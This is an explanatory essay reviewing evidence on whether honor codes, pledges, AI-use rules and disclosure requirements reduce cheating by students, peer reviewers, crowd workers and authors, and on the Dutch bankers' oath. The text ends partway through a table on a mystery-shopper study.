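Stanford students wrote the university's honor code in 1921, and it included promises from both students and instructors. Instructors agreed not to take "unusual or unreasonable precautions" against cheating, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program* (2026). That ruled out proctoring, or having someone in the room to supervise exams.

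Students at the University of Virginia pledge not to "lie, cheat or steal", and until recently the only penalty their honor committee could impose was expulsion. In 1971 a student was expelled for taking cans of Coke from an open vending machine, according to WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*. Since 2023, students who admit guilt can take two semesters' leave or propose a way to make amends.

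Many universities ask much less of students than the traditional honor system does. Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke (2019) found in *Content Matters* that the ten top-ranked US universities all had an academic integrity code, but only four required undergraduates to sign it or pledge to follow it. Researchers have mostly tested the signature, which is only one part of that system.

### Surveys of honor-code colleges

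The best-known evidence for the honor code system as a whole comes from surveys by Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño, published in the 1990s. Students at colleges with honor codes admitted to less cheating than students elsewhere. Supporters of honor codes still cite these surveys, but they cannot show that the codes caused the difference.

Colleges with honor codes differ from other colleges in many ways, and applicants who dislike cheating may prefer them. McCabe and Treviño wrote, in a passage quoted by the plagiarism-detection company Turnitin, that students say they cheat less when they feel part of a campus community and believe their teachers are committed to their courses. A small college with close ties between teachers and students could therefore have both an honor code and little cheating without the code being the cause.

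Self-reports are also a problem because an honor code may change what students admit. Suppose 40% of students cheat at each of two colleges. At the college without a code, 90% of cheaters admit it in a survey, so 36% of students report cheating. At the college with a code, where admitting it also means admitting to a broken promise, only 60% of cheaters do, so 24% of students report cheating. The code would appear to reduce cheating by a third, even though the same share of students cheat at both colleges.

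### Typing a promise or a warning

Researchers can avoid both problems by assigning the promise at random and checking for cheating themselves. Corrigan-Gibbs, Cutrell and colleagues (2015) did this in *Measuring and Maximizing the Effectiveness of Honor Codes in Online Courses*. They studied 409 students taking the online, unsupervised final exam of a free algorithms course for engineering students in India.

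One group received no extra message. A second had to type a promise not to visit other websites or take help from anyone during the exam. A third read a warning that students who cheated might have their exam or course account cancelled and their college informed, and then typed a sentence saying they understood the consequences.

The researchers looked for cheating in two ways. They compared students' written answers with each other and with text on the web, without knowing which group each student belonged to. They also posted the exam questions on a decoy website that came up first in a Google search. The site had a button that offered to show each answer but didn't work, and it recorded which students visited.

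In *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments* (2015), Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues added a second exam with 199 usable results. The table shows the share of students they classified as cheats. The February figure for the promise and the combined figures are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| | No message | Typed promise | Typed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | 34.4% | 25.5% | 15.5% |
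| February 2015 | 26.2% | 26.5% | 12.9% |
| Both exams | 31.7% | 25.9% | 14.6% |

The warning roughly halved cheating. The promise seemed to reduce cheating in the first exam but not in the second, and neither result was statistically significant. A simple calculation from the combined figures gives a range from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 3, so the experiment cannot rule out a useful effect of the promise. The researchers would have needed about 415 students per group, by the sample-size formula, to reliably detect the nine-point fall seen in the first exam, but they had fewer than 140.

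The researchers found the same pattern among 2,378 people doing a paid survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They also tried a more solemn version, in which people recorded themselves reading the promise aloud. They dropped this version after about 79% of that group abandoned the survey, compared with 22% in the other groups.

Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues suspect people take a promise typed on a website less seriously than one signed on paper, because they routinely accept online terms without reading them. This is plausible, but they did not test a paper version. They also worry that a stern warning could put off honest students, or become less effective once students see it often or realise that nobody is checking.

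### Reminders without a promise

In China, a plain reminder worked much better than the typed promise did in India. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2023) ran two randomized studies during unsupervised exams. According to an EdCentral summary, the students were second-year undergraduates taking a midterm psychology quiz, and the researchers shuffled different versions of the quiz booklet among them. The quiz included questions that students could not solve without cheating, according to the newsletter article *Honor codes work*, so a correct answer revealed cheating.

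In the first study, 54.2% of students cheated when the booklet carried no reminder, 31.8% when it described the university's honesty policy without mentioning penalties, and 22.6% when it described two real cases in which cheats had suffered consequences such as losing a degree. Each group had only 80 to 95 students, but the 22-point gap between no reminder and the policy reminder is large enough to stand out in groups of that size.

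Every booklet in the second study mentioned penalties. With that message alone, 26.6% of students cheated. The rate was 17.1% with the policy added and 15.6% with the real cases. Telling students that they were sitting a "trust exam" made little difference, with 24.0% cheating.

None of these students promised anything. Their university already had rules against cheating, so the reminder probably worked by bringing those rules to mind or by suggesting that somebody cared enough to enforce them.

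The message may not need to mention rules. Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues (2026), in *Can Theory-Informed Message Framing Drive Honest and Motivated Performance*, gave 1,232 people online an anagram task with a cash reward. Most first saw one of 45 short messages, such as one saying it was up to them how they tackled the challenge. With a message, the share who cheated on every item fell from 33% to 19%, and the share who never cheated rose from 53% to 63%. The share who cheated on some items rose slightly, from 14% to 18%, so some people may have cheated less without stopping.

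The messages drew on 15 ideas from four psychological theories, and all 15 worked about equally well. On average, at most about 80 people saw messages based on any one idea, so modest differences between the ideas could have gone undetected.

### A signature that made cheating worse

*Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2024), the German study mentioned earlier, tested a signed honesty declaration in supervised exams and found that students who signed cheated more. It measured cheating by comparing the multiple-choice answers of students sitting side by side with those of students sitting apart. Any two students will share some answers because they attended the same lectures, so the pairs sitting apart show how much agreement to expect without copying. If neighbours agree more than that, some of them have probably copied.

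Under ordinary supervision, at least 7.7% of neighbouring pairs had copied. Close monitoring eliminated the copying. Signing an honesty declaration doubled it.

Cagala and colleagues suggest that the declaration weakened the social norm against cheating, perhaps by implying that cheating was common. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Commitment to a No-Cheating Rule Affect Academic Cheating?* (Rincke, Cagala and Glogowsky, 2019), traced the increase in cheating to students of below-average ability and offered a second explanation, reactance, the urge to do something because someone has tried to forbid it.

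Their follow-up experiments gave conflicting results. In *Content Matters*, 303 people in a laboratory drew a random number and earned five euros if they said it was a five. A declaration that appealed to ethical principles made people more honest, and one that threatened punishment made them less honest. But *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments* (Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues, 2024) compared an ethical declaration with one about sanctions and found that neither had any effect. The backfire in the exam may depend on something particular to exams, or the earlier laboratory result may have been due to chance.

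An American study found the opposite of the German one. In *Proof that a simple positive approach can reduce student cheating*, Fendler, Yates and Godbey compared two supervised classrooms with just over 200 students in total and found less copying in the room where students signed an honor code. The title overstates the evidence, because with only one room in each condition, a more watchful supervisor or a few groups of friends could explain the difference.

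### Why the exam experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers measured cheating. In *Do academic honesty statements work?* (2026), Alm, Button and colleagues randomly gave some college students a statement to read and acknowledge, then compared exam scores. They found no statistically significant difference and concluded that such statements are unlikely to be a reliable tool, though they noted other possible explanations.

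Scores are an insensitive measure of cheating. Suppose an honor statement lowers the share of students who cheat from 30% to 20%, and cheating adds five points to a student's score out of 100. The average score would fall by only half a point. If scores typically differ from the average by 15 points, a trial would need about 14,000 students per group to detect that fall reliably.

Cheating may not raise marks. In the first Indian exam, students who cheated answered 30% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 40% for honest students, and none of the copied written answers was correct. Two students pasted in a sentence about cowbirds from an ornithology journal because the question mentioned "risky edges" in a graph and the paper discussed the edges of habitats. A pledge that stopped all of this cheating would not have changed the average score.

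*Academic integrity in on-line exams* (Klijn, Mdaghri Alaoui and Vorsatz, 2022) used a more precise measure of cheating. Almost 500 students in Spain took an unsupervised online exam in which some saw a question early and others saw it later. Those who saw it later gave 7.7% more correct answers and took 18.1% less time, which suggests that classmates had passed on answers. A reminder of the university's code of ethics, sent to some students halfway through, made no difference, though by then anyone who meant to share answers had probably arranged to do so.

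| Study | What students saw | How researchers measured cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues | Promise typed before an online exam | Copied answers and visits to a decoy site | Small fall, could be chance |
| Zhao and colleagues | Policy reminder on the quiz booklet | Correct answers to questions students could not solve honestly | Fell from 54.2% to 31.8% |
| Klijn and colleagues | Ethics reminder halfway through | Better and faster answers to questions others had already seen | No change |
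| Alm and colleagues | Statement to read and acknowledge | Exam scores | No significant difference |
| Cagala and colleagues | Signed declaration in a supervised exam | Similar answers from neighbours | Copying doubled |

The studies also measured different kinds of cheating. The Indian researchers could miss a student who searched on a phone, and the German method detects only copying from a neighbour. The messages varied too, from a promise to a reminder to a notice that students acknowledged. Because of these differences, an average of the results would not describe any of the studies. The most favourable result came from a reminder, and none of the randomized exam studies in the table shows a clear benefit from a promise.

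### What supervision adds

The evidence that watching students reduces copying is stronger. In *Catching Cheating Students*, Levitt and Lin (2019) used matching answers to estimate that at least 10% of students in a science course at a top university had cheated. When the university seated students at random and watched them more closely, cheating almost disappeared. Either change could explain the drop, since both happened together, but the result is consistent with the German one.

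Students also respond to being caught. In *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates*, Dench and Joyce told some students that their university could detect plagiarism, which had little effect. Telling students who had cheated that they had been caught and were now on a watch list reduced later attempts by at least 65%. The warning in the Indian exams worked without anyone having been caught, perhaps because students typed it out just before they started. Dench and Joyce's result suggests that such a threat may stop working unless someone enforces it.

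One set of experiments contradicts all this. In *Effectiveness of Unproctored vs. Teacher-Proctored Exams in Reducing Students’ Cheating*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned university students to take exams with or without a teacher supervising. Across four preregistered studies, students cheated significantly less when unsupervised. Reminders of academic integrity also reduced cheating.

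These were real exams with random assignment, so the result deserves weight. Students may behave better when a university shows that it trusts them, although in the same team's earlier work, just telling students that they were sitting a trust exam achieved little. The supervision may also have been ordinary, with a teacher at the front of the room, whereas the German researchers tested close monitoring. That could explain why supervision failed to help, but not why it did harm. Until another team repeats the finding, it is a good reason to doubt that an adult's presence is enough to prevent cheating, but a weak reason to stop careful supervision.

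### Princeton and Stanford change course

On 11 May 2026, Princeton's faculty voted to supervise all in-person exams from 1 July, ending 133 years of unsupervised exams. *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports that only one person voted against the change. Michael Gordin, the dean of the college, wrote the proposal after students and faculty increasingly asked for supervision because they believed cheating in exams had become widespread.

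Gordin gave two reasons the old system no longer worked. A student with an AI tool on a small device can cheat easily, and classmates are much less likely to notice this than a student leaning over to see a neighbour's paper. Those who do notice are reluctant to report it, because they fear that other students will shame them or publish their personal details online. More of them now report anonymously, which makes cases hard to investigate.

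In a 2025 survey by Princeton's student newspaper, The Daily Princetonian, 44.6% of seniors said they knew of honor code violations that they had not reported, according to WHYY. This shows that many students did not fulfill their duty to report, but it does not measure how common cheating was, since many students may know about the same incident.

Student opinion was close to evenly split. Isaac Bernstein of the undergraduate student government surveyed 806 students, of whom 50.1% favoured supervised exams and 44.9% opposed them. Even a perfectly random sample of that size could be off by about three points, so the survey cannot establish that a majority was in favour. The current and former student chairs of the Honor Committee endorsed the plan.

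The new proctors will note what they see without interrupting anyone, report suspected violations to the Honor Committee, and testify if asked. Students on that committee will still decide the cases.

Stanford had made a more cautious change a few weeks earlier, on 23 April, when its Faculty Senate voted unanimously to allow proctoring but not require it. The vote followed a pilot that began in 2024. Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, who co-chaired the group that ran the pilot, said the old expectations placed an "unsustainable moral burden" on students, who felt they had to either cheat to keep up or report their peers. According to Stanford's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026), instructors in the pilot said proctoring clarified standards and reduced students' frustration. These are opinions, and the university's account gives no figures on whether cheating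 fell.

Stanford recorded 136 honor code violations in 2018–19, of which students reported two, and 393 in 2020–21, of which students reported none. Both years came before ChatGPT, so it cannot have caused the lack of student reports. Brian Conrad, a mathematics professor who worked on the pilot, told The Stanford Daily that the system had been broken for a long time and that ChatGPT helped win support for the pilot by making existing problems clearer.

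### The case against proctors

Several Princeton alumni objected to proctoring in comments on Bonette's article. One from the class of 1969 argued that it implies the university expects students to cheat and then lie when they sign the pledge. Another, from the class of 1958, remembered feeling a small surge of pride each time he signed, and expected both the pride and the trust to fade.

In a 2020 newspaper article discussed in *Using an Honor Code as a Moral Reminder* (Weiner, 2022), the philosopher Christian Miller argued that students who keep an honor pledge are choosing not to cheat, whereas supervised students may be unable to. If a university wants graduates who behave well when nobody is watching, constantly supervised exams give them no practice at it.

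This is the best argument for honor codes, but it depends on students keeping the promise. When many break it, honest students also learn from an unsupervised exam that being honest loses them marks. In *AI makes university honour codes more necessary than ever*, Gift and Norman (2023) argue that colleges should respond to AI by building a deeper culture of honor, with a contract at orientation and a pledge on all assessed work. They concede that even well-established codes can fail, citing the 18 midshipmen who left the US Naval Academy after a cheating scandal in 2021.

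Some of the alumni wanted Princeton to change its exams instead. The one from the class of 1969 suggested allowing the internet in some exams and, in others, having students hand in their phones and write by hand. Another, a former professor of aerospace engineering, recalled giving large classes open-book exams, in which students gained nothing by sneaking a look at a formula. These proposals would remove much of the temptation to cheat, though a student could still get a chatbot to solve an open-internet exam unless the questions were designed with that in mind.

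### What a pledge needs when cheating is hard to see

The same professor remarked that students had in effect proctored each other for as long as they reported violations. The traditional honor code therefore never relied on a promise alone. It had its own form of supervision, and the chance that a cheat faced a penalty was

chance of penalty = chance that someone notices × chance that they report it × chance that the committee upholds it

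An honor code can keep the same wording and penalties while its enforcement nearly disappears. As a hypothetical example, suppose classmates once noticed half of all cheating and reported a fifth of what they noticed, and four in five reports led to a penalty. A student who cheated would have had an 8% chance of being penalized. If classmates now notice a tenth of cheating and report a twentieth of what they notice, and the same share of reports leads to a penalty, the chance falls to 0.4%.

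A proctor mainly makes it more likely that noticed cheating is reported, because reporting is the proctor's job and carries little social risk. Cheating is more likely to be noticed only if the proctor can spot a phone under a desk or an earpiece under long hair. Collecting phones at the door would probably do more to prevent cheating with AI than adding a second proctor. It also makes cheating harder for everyone without requiring students to accuse classmates.

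A low-stakes quiz may not need supervision. A short statement of the rule at the top of the first page is easy to add, and in the Chinese study it prevented a good deal of cheating. But almost a third of the students who read it still cheated, as did about a quarter of those in India who typed a promise. A university that awards degrees or scholarships based on exam results can hardly accept those rates.

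It is less clear whether students should still sign the pledge when a proctor is in the room. Signing preserves a tradition that many students value, but results from the German exams suggest that it could do harm. Princeton and Stanford both have enough large courses to test this by printing the pledge on a random half of the exam papers and comparing how often neighbours' answers match.

Proctors can't supervise essays and problem sets that students complete in their own rooms. Conrad therefore expects grades to depend more on timed exams, which he regrets. Teachers who want to keep assigning take-home work will have to rely largely on students to report their own use of AI.

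## Asking people to limit or disclose their use of AI

Researchers who review conference papers work unsupervised, like students writing essays in their rooms. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in its field, asked its reviewers to follow a rule about AI use and then checked whether they did.

ICML wrote two rules for reviewers' use of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The strict rule banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing. The permissive rule let reviewers use them to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Reviewers said which rule they preferred, and the organizers did not assign the strict rule to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive one. They hoped that people who had largely opted in would be more likely to comply (*Introducing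 ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025).

In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report that they used hidden marks in papers to detect LLM use in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. Of the 506, 398 were reviewing because they had submitted papers of their own, and the organizers rejected the 497 papers linked to them.

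### How many reviewers broke the ban

The organizers caught a breach in 795 reviews, which is 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 written by reviewers under the ban (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The share of all reviews at the conference is lower, about 1%, because that total includes many reviews by people under the permissive rule. About 63% of the 17,886 reviewers were under the ban, so between 4% and 5% of that group were caught at least once.

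That figure is a minimum. The organizers checked every flagged review by hand and put the chance of a single false accusation at 1 in 10,000, so they are unlikely to have overcounted. But their method could catch only some of the most careless breaches. It would have missed a reviewer who broke the ban by asking a chatbot to explain a proof and then wrote the review herself.

Kim and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey and put a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

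| Method | What it counted | Result under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | Reviews with strong evidence of LLM use | 1.5% of about 53,000 reviews |
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who admitted using an LLM | 22.5% of 732 reviewers |
| AI-text detector | Reviews not classed as human-written | 51.8% of 500 reviews |

The survey figure is probably too low because the survey left out the people the organizers had caught, relied on confessions, and over-represented winners of the conference's top reviewing award. The detector figure could be too high, since detectors make mistakes and the ban allowed ordinary spelling and grammar checkers, some of which now rely on LLMs. At least a fifth of the reviewers who agreed to the ban probably broke it, but the upper limit is unknown.

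### What the ban changed

Counting breaches doesn't show whether the agreement worked, because a ban that many people break may still restrain others. ICML randomly assigned some of the reviewers who had said they would accept either rule, putting 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive rule. It had no group without a rule. The detector classed 48.2% of the sampled reviews from the ban group as human-written, compared with 35.4% from the permissive group, a gap of 12.8 percentage points (with a confidence interval of roughly 7 to 19 by a simple calculation).

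The stricter rule therefore seems to have changed about one review in eight. The experiment compared a ban with a looser rule, not a promise with no promise. Reviewers under the ban knew they could lose their own papers if they broke it, and they saw a reminder of their rule on every assigned paper. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the penalty and the reminders from the effect of the agreement itself.

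The experiment clearly shows the selection effect. Among reviewers who had asked for the ban and got it, the detector classed 59% of reviews as human-written, compared with 29% among those who had asked for the permissive rule and got it. Anyone comparing only these two groups would have attributed a 30-point difference to the ban, more than twice the difference between the randomized groups.

The reviewers' explanations also suggest that the policy mattered to some of them. Of the 609 non-users who explained why they had avoided LLMs, 61.7% mentioned the policy. Those who admitted to inappropriate or borderline use tended to blame too many papers, too little time, or doubt about what was allowed.

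### Requests and barriers in paid online work

Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, have more to gain from a chatbot than reviewers do, because finishing faster means earning more per hour. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked 720 of them to summarize a medical abstract in about 100 words (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). The researchers gave some workers no instruction about LLMs, asked some to use their own words, and asked others not to use LLMs. They combined these conditions with two technical barriers, showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. They used a detector trained on this task to estimate how many summaries came from an LLM.

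| | No barrier | Text shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

On average, the direct request lowered LLM use by about six percentage points, and each barrier lowered it by seven or eight. The indirect request had no clear effect. LLM use was lowest when a direct request was combined with a barrier, but even then LLMs probably wrote about one summary in six.

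With no barrier, the share of workers who said they had used ChatGPT was 15.8% without a request and 3.0% after a direct one. A researcher who relied on these answers would have thought that the request had nearly solved the problem, but the detector's estimate had barely changed. Of 31 workers who had clearly used an LLM, because they finished impossibly fast or pasted in stray text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

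These workers were asked not to use LLMs but made no promise, so a pledge might have worked better. The request also had a drawback, as workers who received it included fewer of the abstract's key terms in their summaries. The barriers are less effective now that chatbots can read images. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers said they had seen LLM-generated ones. The most experienced researchers were more likely to say so, which suggests that others had missed them.

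### Students' AI declarations

Many universities now allow some AI use and ask students to declare it. At King's Business School in London, 74% of students did not complete a mandatory declaration on a coursework coversheet, according to *Structuring Transparency* (2026), a study by the lecturer Chahna Gonsalves. Students interviewed for the study blamed fear of academic consequences, ambiguous guidelines, inconsistent enforcement and peer influence. They felt that declaring AI use was like admitting to plagiarism.

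A blank form doesn't prove that a student hid anything, because students who hadn't used AI might also have skipped it. Kohli's *Disclosure or Disarray?* makes a stronger claim, describing the 74% who didn't fill it in as students who had used AI and failed to declare it. The University of Southampton's *Why and how to construct an AI declaration* cites a 2025 national survey in which 88% of students had used generative AI for assessments. The King's declarations date from a year or two earlier, when AI use was less common. But even if only half of the King's students were using AI by then, at least 24% of them must have used it without declaring it, since only 26% filled in the form.

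Other courses have had higher disclosure rates. At the University of Cape Town, all students on one course completed a declaration form with their assignment, though a handful seemed dishonest. *Code Is Cheap. Show Me the Talk* (2026) describes a data visualization course that gave extra credit for disclosure, where 65.8% of team submissions reported AI use in the first assignment and 43.6% in the second. Neither course had a comparison group, and the extra credit could have tempted teams to report AI use that never happened.

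Telling students about an AI policy may not be enough to change how much they use AI. For *Student Perceptions of AI-Assisted Writing and Academic Integrity*, Lund, Mannuru and colleagues (2025) surveyed 401 students at US universities in April 2024. Students' beliefs about whether AI-assisted writing was ethical predicted how much they used it, but awareness of their university's policy did not.

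This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The measure of AI use seems to overlap with students' ratings of how serious each kind of use was, which would naturally correlate with their ethical beliefs. The estimate for policy awareness is also very imprecise, with a confidence interval that ranges from more than halving the odds of a higher score to multiplying them by nearly five. And knowing that a policy exists doesn't mean a student has promised to follow it.

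### Authors' disclosures to journals

Most leading journals require authors to disclose AI use, but very few authors seem to do so. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had an AI policy, which nearly always required disclosure. They estimated that AI-generated text in papers grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without.

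He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 (0.1%) disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but they estimated that about 40 papers then showed signs of AI for each one that disclosed it, which implies about 17% of all papers. Two-thirds of the disclosures came from journals with a policy. About the same share of journals have a policy, so requiring disclosure may have had little effect on it either.

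The true gap is probably smaller. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments, but a few journals collect them in a cover letter or through the submission system. They also had no dates for the policies, some of which may have been too new to affect the papers they studied. Still, another publisher has found a similar gap. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that the American Association for Cancer Research found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted to its journals in 2024. Fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use of AI, although the publisher required it.

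Computer science conferences get far more disclosures. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found statements in 64% of papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2026 and 40% of papers accepted by the EMNLP conference in 2025. ICLR encouraged authors to put the statement in a separate section, and EMNLP let them use a checklist they already had to submit. The ease of disclosing may explain the higher rates, but computer scientists may also be more comfortable admitting that they use AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi had no separate estimate of how many authors had used it.

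Many of the statements are not very informative. Almost all of ICLR's (96.5%) mention editing text, which the 109 researchers Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed thought rarely needed disclosing. Only 2.1% mention generating artificial data, the use those researchers most wanted to know about. Some of this gap must reflect actual use, since far more people use AI to edit text than to generate data. But 95 unrelated submissions contained an identical three-paragraph statement, which covered everything a reader might want to know but can hardly have described accurately how 95 different teams worked.

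### What an AI pledge should contain

Someone writing a pledge for a class or a workplace can base four parts of it on this evidence. The examples below are for a course that assigns essays.

| Part | Example | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and forbidden uses, by task | "I may use AI to find sources and correct my grammar. I will not use it to plan or write my argument." | Partly. Specific wording did well in the tax game, but that game had nothing to do with AI. |
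| An easy way to disclose | A question on the upload page, with boxes for each permitted use and one for "something else" | Untested. Cape Town and the computer science conferences are encouraging, but had no comparison groups. |
| No penalty for honest disclosure | "If I say that I used AI for something forbidden, I can redo that part without facing a misconduct case." | Untested. It responds to the fear that students described at King's. |
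| A stated check | "My teacher will ask some of us, chosen at random, to explain our essays in person." | Partly. A typed warning about penalties roughly halved cheating in the Indian exams, but those were not tests of AI use. |

A list of tasks will always have gaps. ICML's permissive rule was much more precise than India's mass AI pledge, yet 36.5% of the reviewers under it admitted to using AI in a way it expressly forbade. The rule didn't mention checking whether a paper was technically correct, and 40.7% of them reported using AI for that. A pledge could cover such gaps by asking people to check before using AI for anything not on the list. Gonsalves, who ran the King's study, told Kohli that she would rather give students clear instructions on acceptable use for each task than ask for more elaborate disclosures.

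The promise not to penalize disclosure is harder to get right. If honest students lose marks for admitting what others conceal, the declaration rewards lying. Jeannie Marie Paterson, who directs a centre for AI ethics at the University of Melbourne, gave Kohli this reason why disclosure should not be the sole basis for a penalty. But if disclosure excuses everything, a student can have a chatbot write the whole essay, declare it and still get the grade. Making students who disclose forbidden use redo that part of the work is a compromise. They gain nothing from the shortcut but aren't penalized for admitting it, and hidden use remains an offence.

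A teacher could test this with two versions of the upload page. If 26% of students completed the declaration under the ordinary version, as at King's, and the teacher hoped to raise that to 40%, the test would need about 176 students per version. The teacher would also need to talk to some students in both groups about their essays to check whether the declarations were true.

Talking to students is probably a better check than an AI detector. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) describes a detector that flagged up to 2.2% of a journal's articles in some months before chatbots were popular. At that rate, a teacher with 500 honest essays would wrongly suspect 11 students. The same detector flagged only 40% of the papers that disclosed LLM use, though some of that use may have been very light. A short conversation can also go wrong, especially with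 a nervous student, but it gives the student a chance to show that they understand the work. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) suggests that UK students use AI very differently when they know they will have to account for their work.

Employers can use software logs to check whether staff follow rules about confidential data, and managers can ask questions to check whether they follow rules about quality. Employers can also make the promise easier to keep, which teachers often can't. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which about half of employees said they used AI in ways that broke their organization's policy. They also cite a study in which workers preferred a commercial AI tool to the internal ones their employer had approved. An accounting firm whose approved chatbot is slow or hard to use should expect staff to keep using their own accounts, even if they have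 signed a pledge. Buying a better tool might help more than rewriting the pledge.

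## Oaths for bankers and accountants

The law in the Netherlands has required everyone who works for a Dutch bank to swear an oath since 2015, and everyone with a Dutch professional accounting degree since 2016. These are the best available tests of a professional oath, partly because whole occupations have to swear, so the results can't be due to honest people volunteering. Researchers have also studied real work, namely the advice that bank staff gave customers and the accounts that companies published.

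Compulsion has a drawback for researchers, though. If every banker swears, there are no unsworn bankers to compare them with.

### What bankers swear

*The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2022) gives the oath's text in English. Bankers promise to work ethically and with care, and to balance the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society while making "the customer's interests central". They also promise to obey the law, keep confidences, not abuse their knowledge, act openly and accountably, and try to improve trust in the financial sector. They can swear to God or simply promise, and they sign the text at a ceremony their employer arranges.

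All new and existing bank employees in the Netherlands must take an oath or solemn affirmation, according to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Oath or solemn affirmation in the financial sector*. That includes receptionists and marketing staff. The government began in 2013 with directors and supervisory board members, as part of an effort to restore trust after the financial crisis. When it proposed to include all employees, its legal adviser, the Council of State, objected that an oath for such a large and varied group could become routine. Loonen and Rutgers's *Swearing to be a Good Banker* (2016) reports that the finance minister told The New York Times he did not know whether the oath would work.

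### How the Netherlands enforced the oath

Dutch banks must also place their staff under a disciplinary scheme, which the Foundation for Banking Ethics Enforcement ran from April 2015. Anyone could report a bank employee for breaking the code of conduct attached to the oath. The banking association NVB told staff that they could be reported up to five years after a breach, even if they had left the bank. The foundation's director rejected weak reports, settled some cases and took others to a disciplinary committee. The committee could order training, issue a reprimand, impose a fine of up to €25,000 or ban someone from banking for up to three years.

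*Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers* (Herregodts, Winter and colleagues, 2024) compiles the case numbers, mostly from the foundation's annual reports and published rulings. By the end of 2023 the foundation had received 1,296 reports, 391 from banks and 905 from customers and others. In a workforce of about 69,000, an employee had roughly a 0.26% chance of being reported in any year.

The committee issued 214 rulings, 76 of them about staff who had copied customers' signatures. Herregodts and colleagues found 141 other rulings on the foundation's website, slightly more than the annual reports imply. The committee upheld the complaint in 131 of these and banned 101 people for periods ranging from two weeks to three years. The most common offence was looking up customers' accounts without a business reason (42 cases).

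These penalties are serious, but they rarely concern the oath's central promise. The chair told Herregodts and colleagues that the committee almost never received cases about employees putting the bank's interests before the customer's. This is probably because banks made about 95% of the reports that led to a complaint before the committee. A bank has good reason to report an employee who snoops or steals, but much less reason to report one who earns it money by selling customers loans they don't need. The customer may never find out that the advice was poor.

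Of the four largest banks, one made 215 reports and another made five. Differences in size or conduct probably do not fully explain the gap. Cases were also slow, and those closed in 2023 took an average of 541 days.

In September 2026 the foundation announced that it would stop and complained that banks were frustrating every improvement to the system, according to Nieuws.nl's *Stichting achter tuchtrecht voor banken stopt* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *Heinen komt niet met eigen alternatief voor tuchtrecht banken* (2026) reports that the finance ministry will not set up an independent alternative. The banking association thinks banks can develop the system themselves, according to Nieuws.nl's *Banken kunnen tuchtrecht zelf ontwikkelen, vindt NVB* (2026). But the law that Herregodts and colleagues describe requires an independent outside body to run the system, so the banks would still have to find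 one.

Some critics would rather abolish the disciplinary system. *Het bancaire tuchtrecht kan opgeheven* (2026), from the advocacy group HRIF.EU, argues that the system was originally meant to judge the moral decisions of top bankers, and that extending the oath to all staff defeated that aim. The case record partly supports this, since the subject matter of the complaints suggests that many of the accused were junior staff who dealt directly with customers.

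### Reminding advisers of their oath

Weitzel and Kirchler tested the promise the disciplinary committee rarely examined. Between August 2019 and March 2020, they sent 51 trained mystery shoppers to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks. Each asked an adviser about borrowing €8,000 for a car and mentioned having €12,000 in savings with no particular plans for it.

The bank would profit from the loan, but the customer would do better to buy the car with savings, because loans charge far more interest than savings earn. A Dutch budgeting institute recommended that someone in this position keep about €3,800 in reserve, which left €8,200, enough for the car. Dutch advisers may not earn commission on such a loan, but selling one could help them meet targets or win promotion.

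Weitzel and Kirchler randomly assigned 67 advisers to each of three conditions. In the first, the visitor described the situation and asked for advice. In the second, the visitor first said they had heard that all bank employees take an oath, and asked what it was for. In the third, the visitor complained that their own bank seemed to care more about profits than clients and asked how this bank protected its clients' interests, without mentioning the oath.

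After leaving, visitors rated how strongly the adviser had recommended the loan and the savings, each on a scale from 0 to 6. Weitzel and Kirchler counted advice as favouring the bank if the loan got the higher rating. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their figures.

| | No reminder | Question about clients' interests | Question about the oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured the loan | 46.3% | 35.8% | 29.9% |
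| Favoured neither | 4.5% | 11.9% | 17.9% |
| Favoured the savings | 49.3% | 52.2% | 52.2% |

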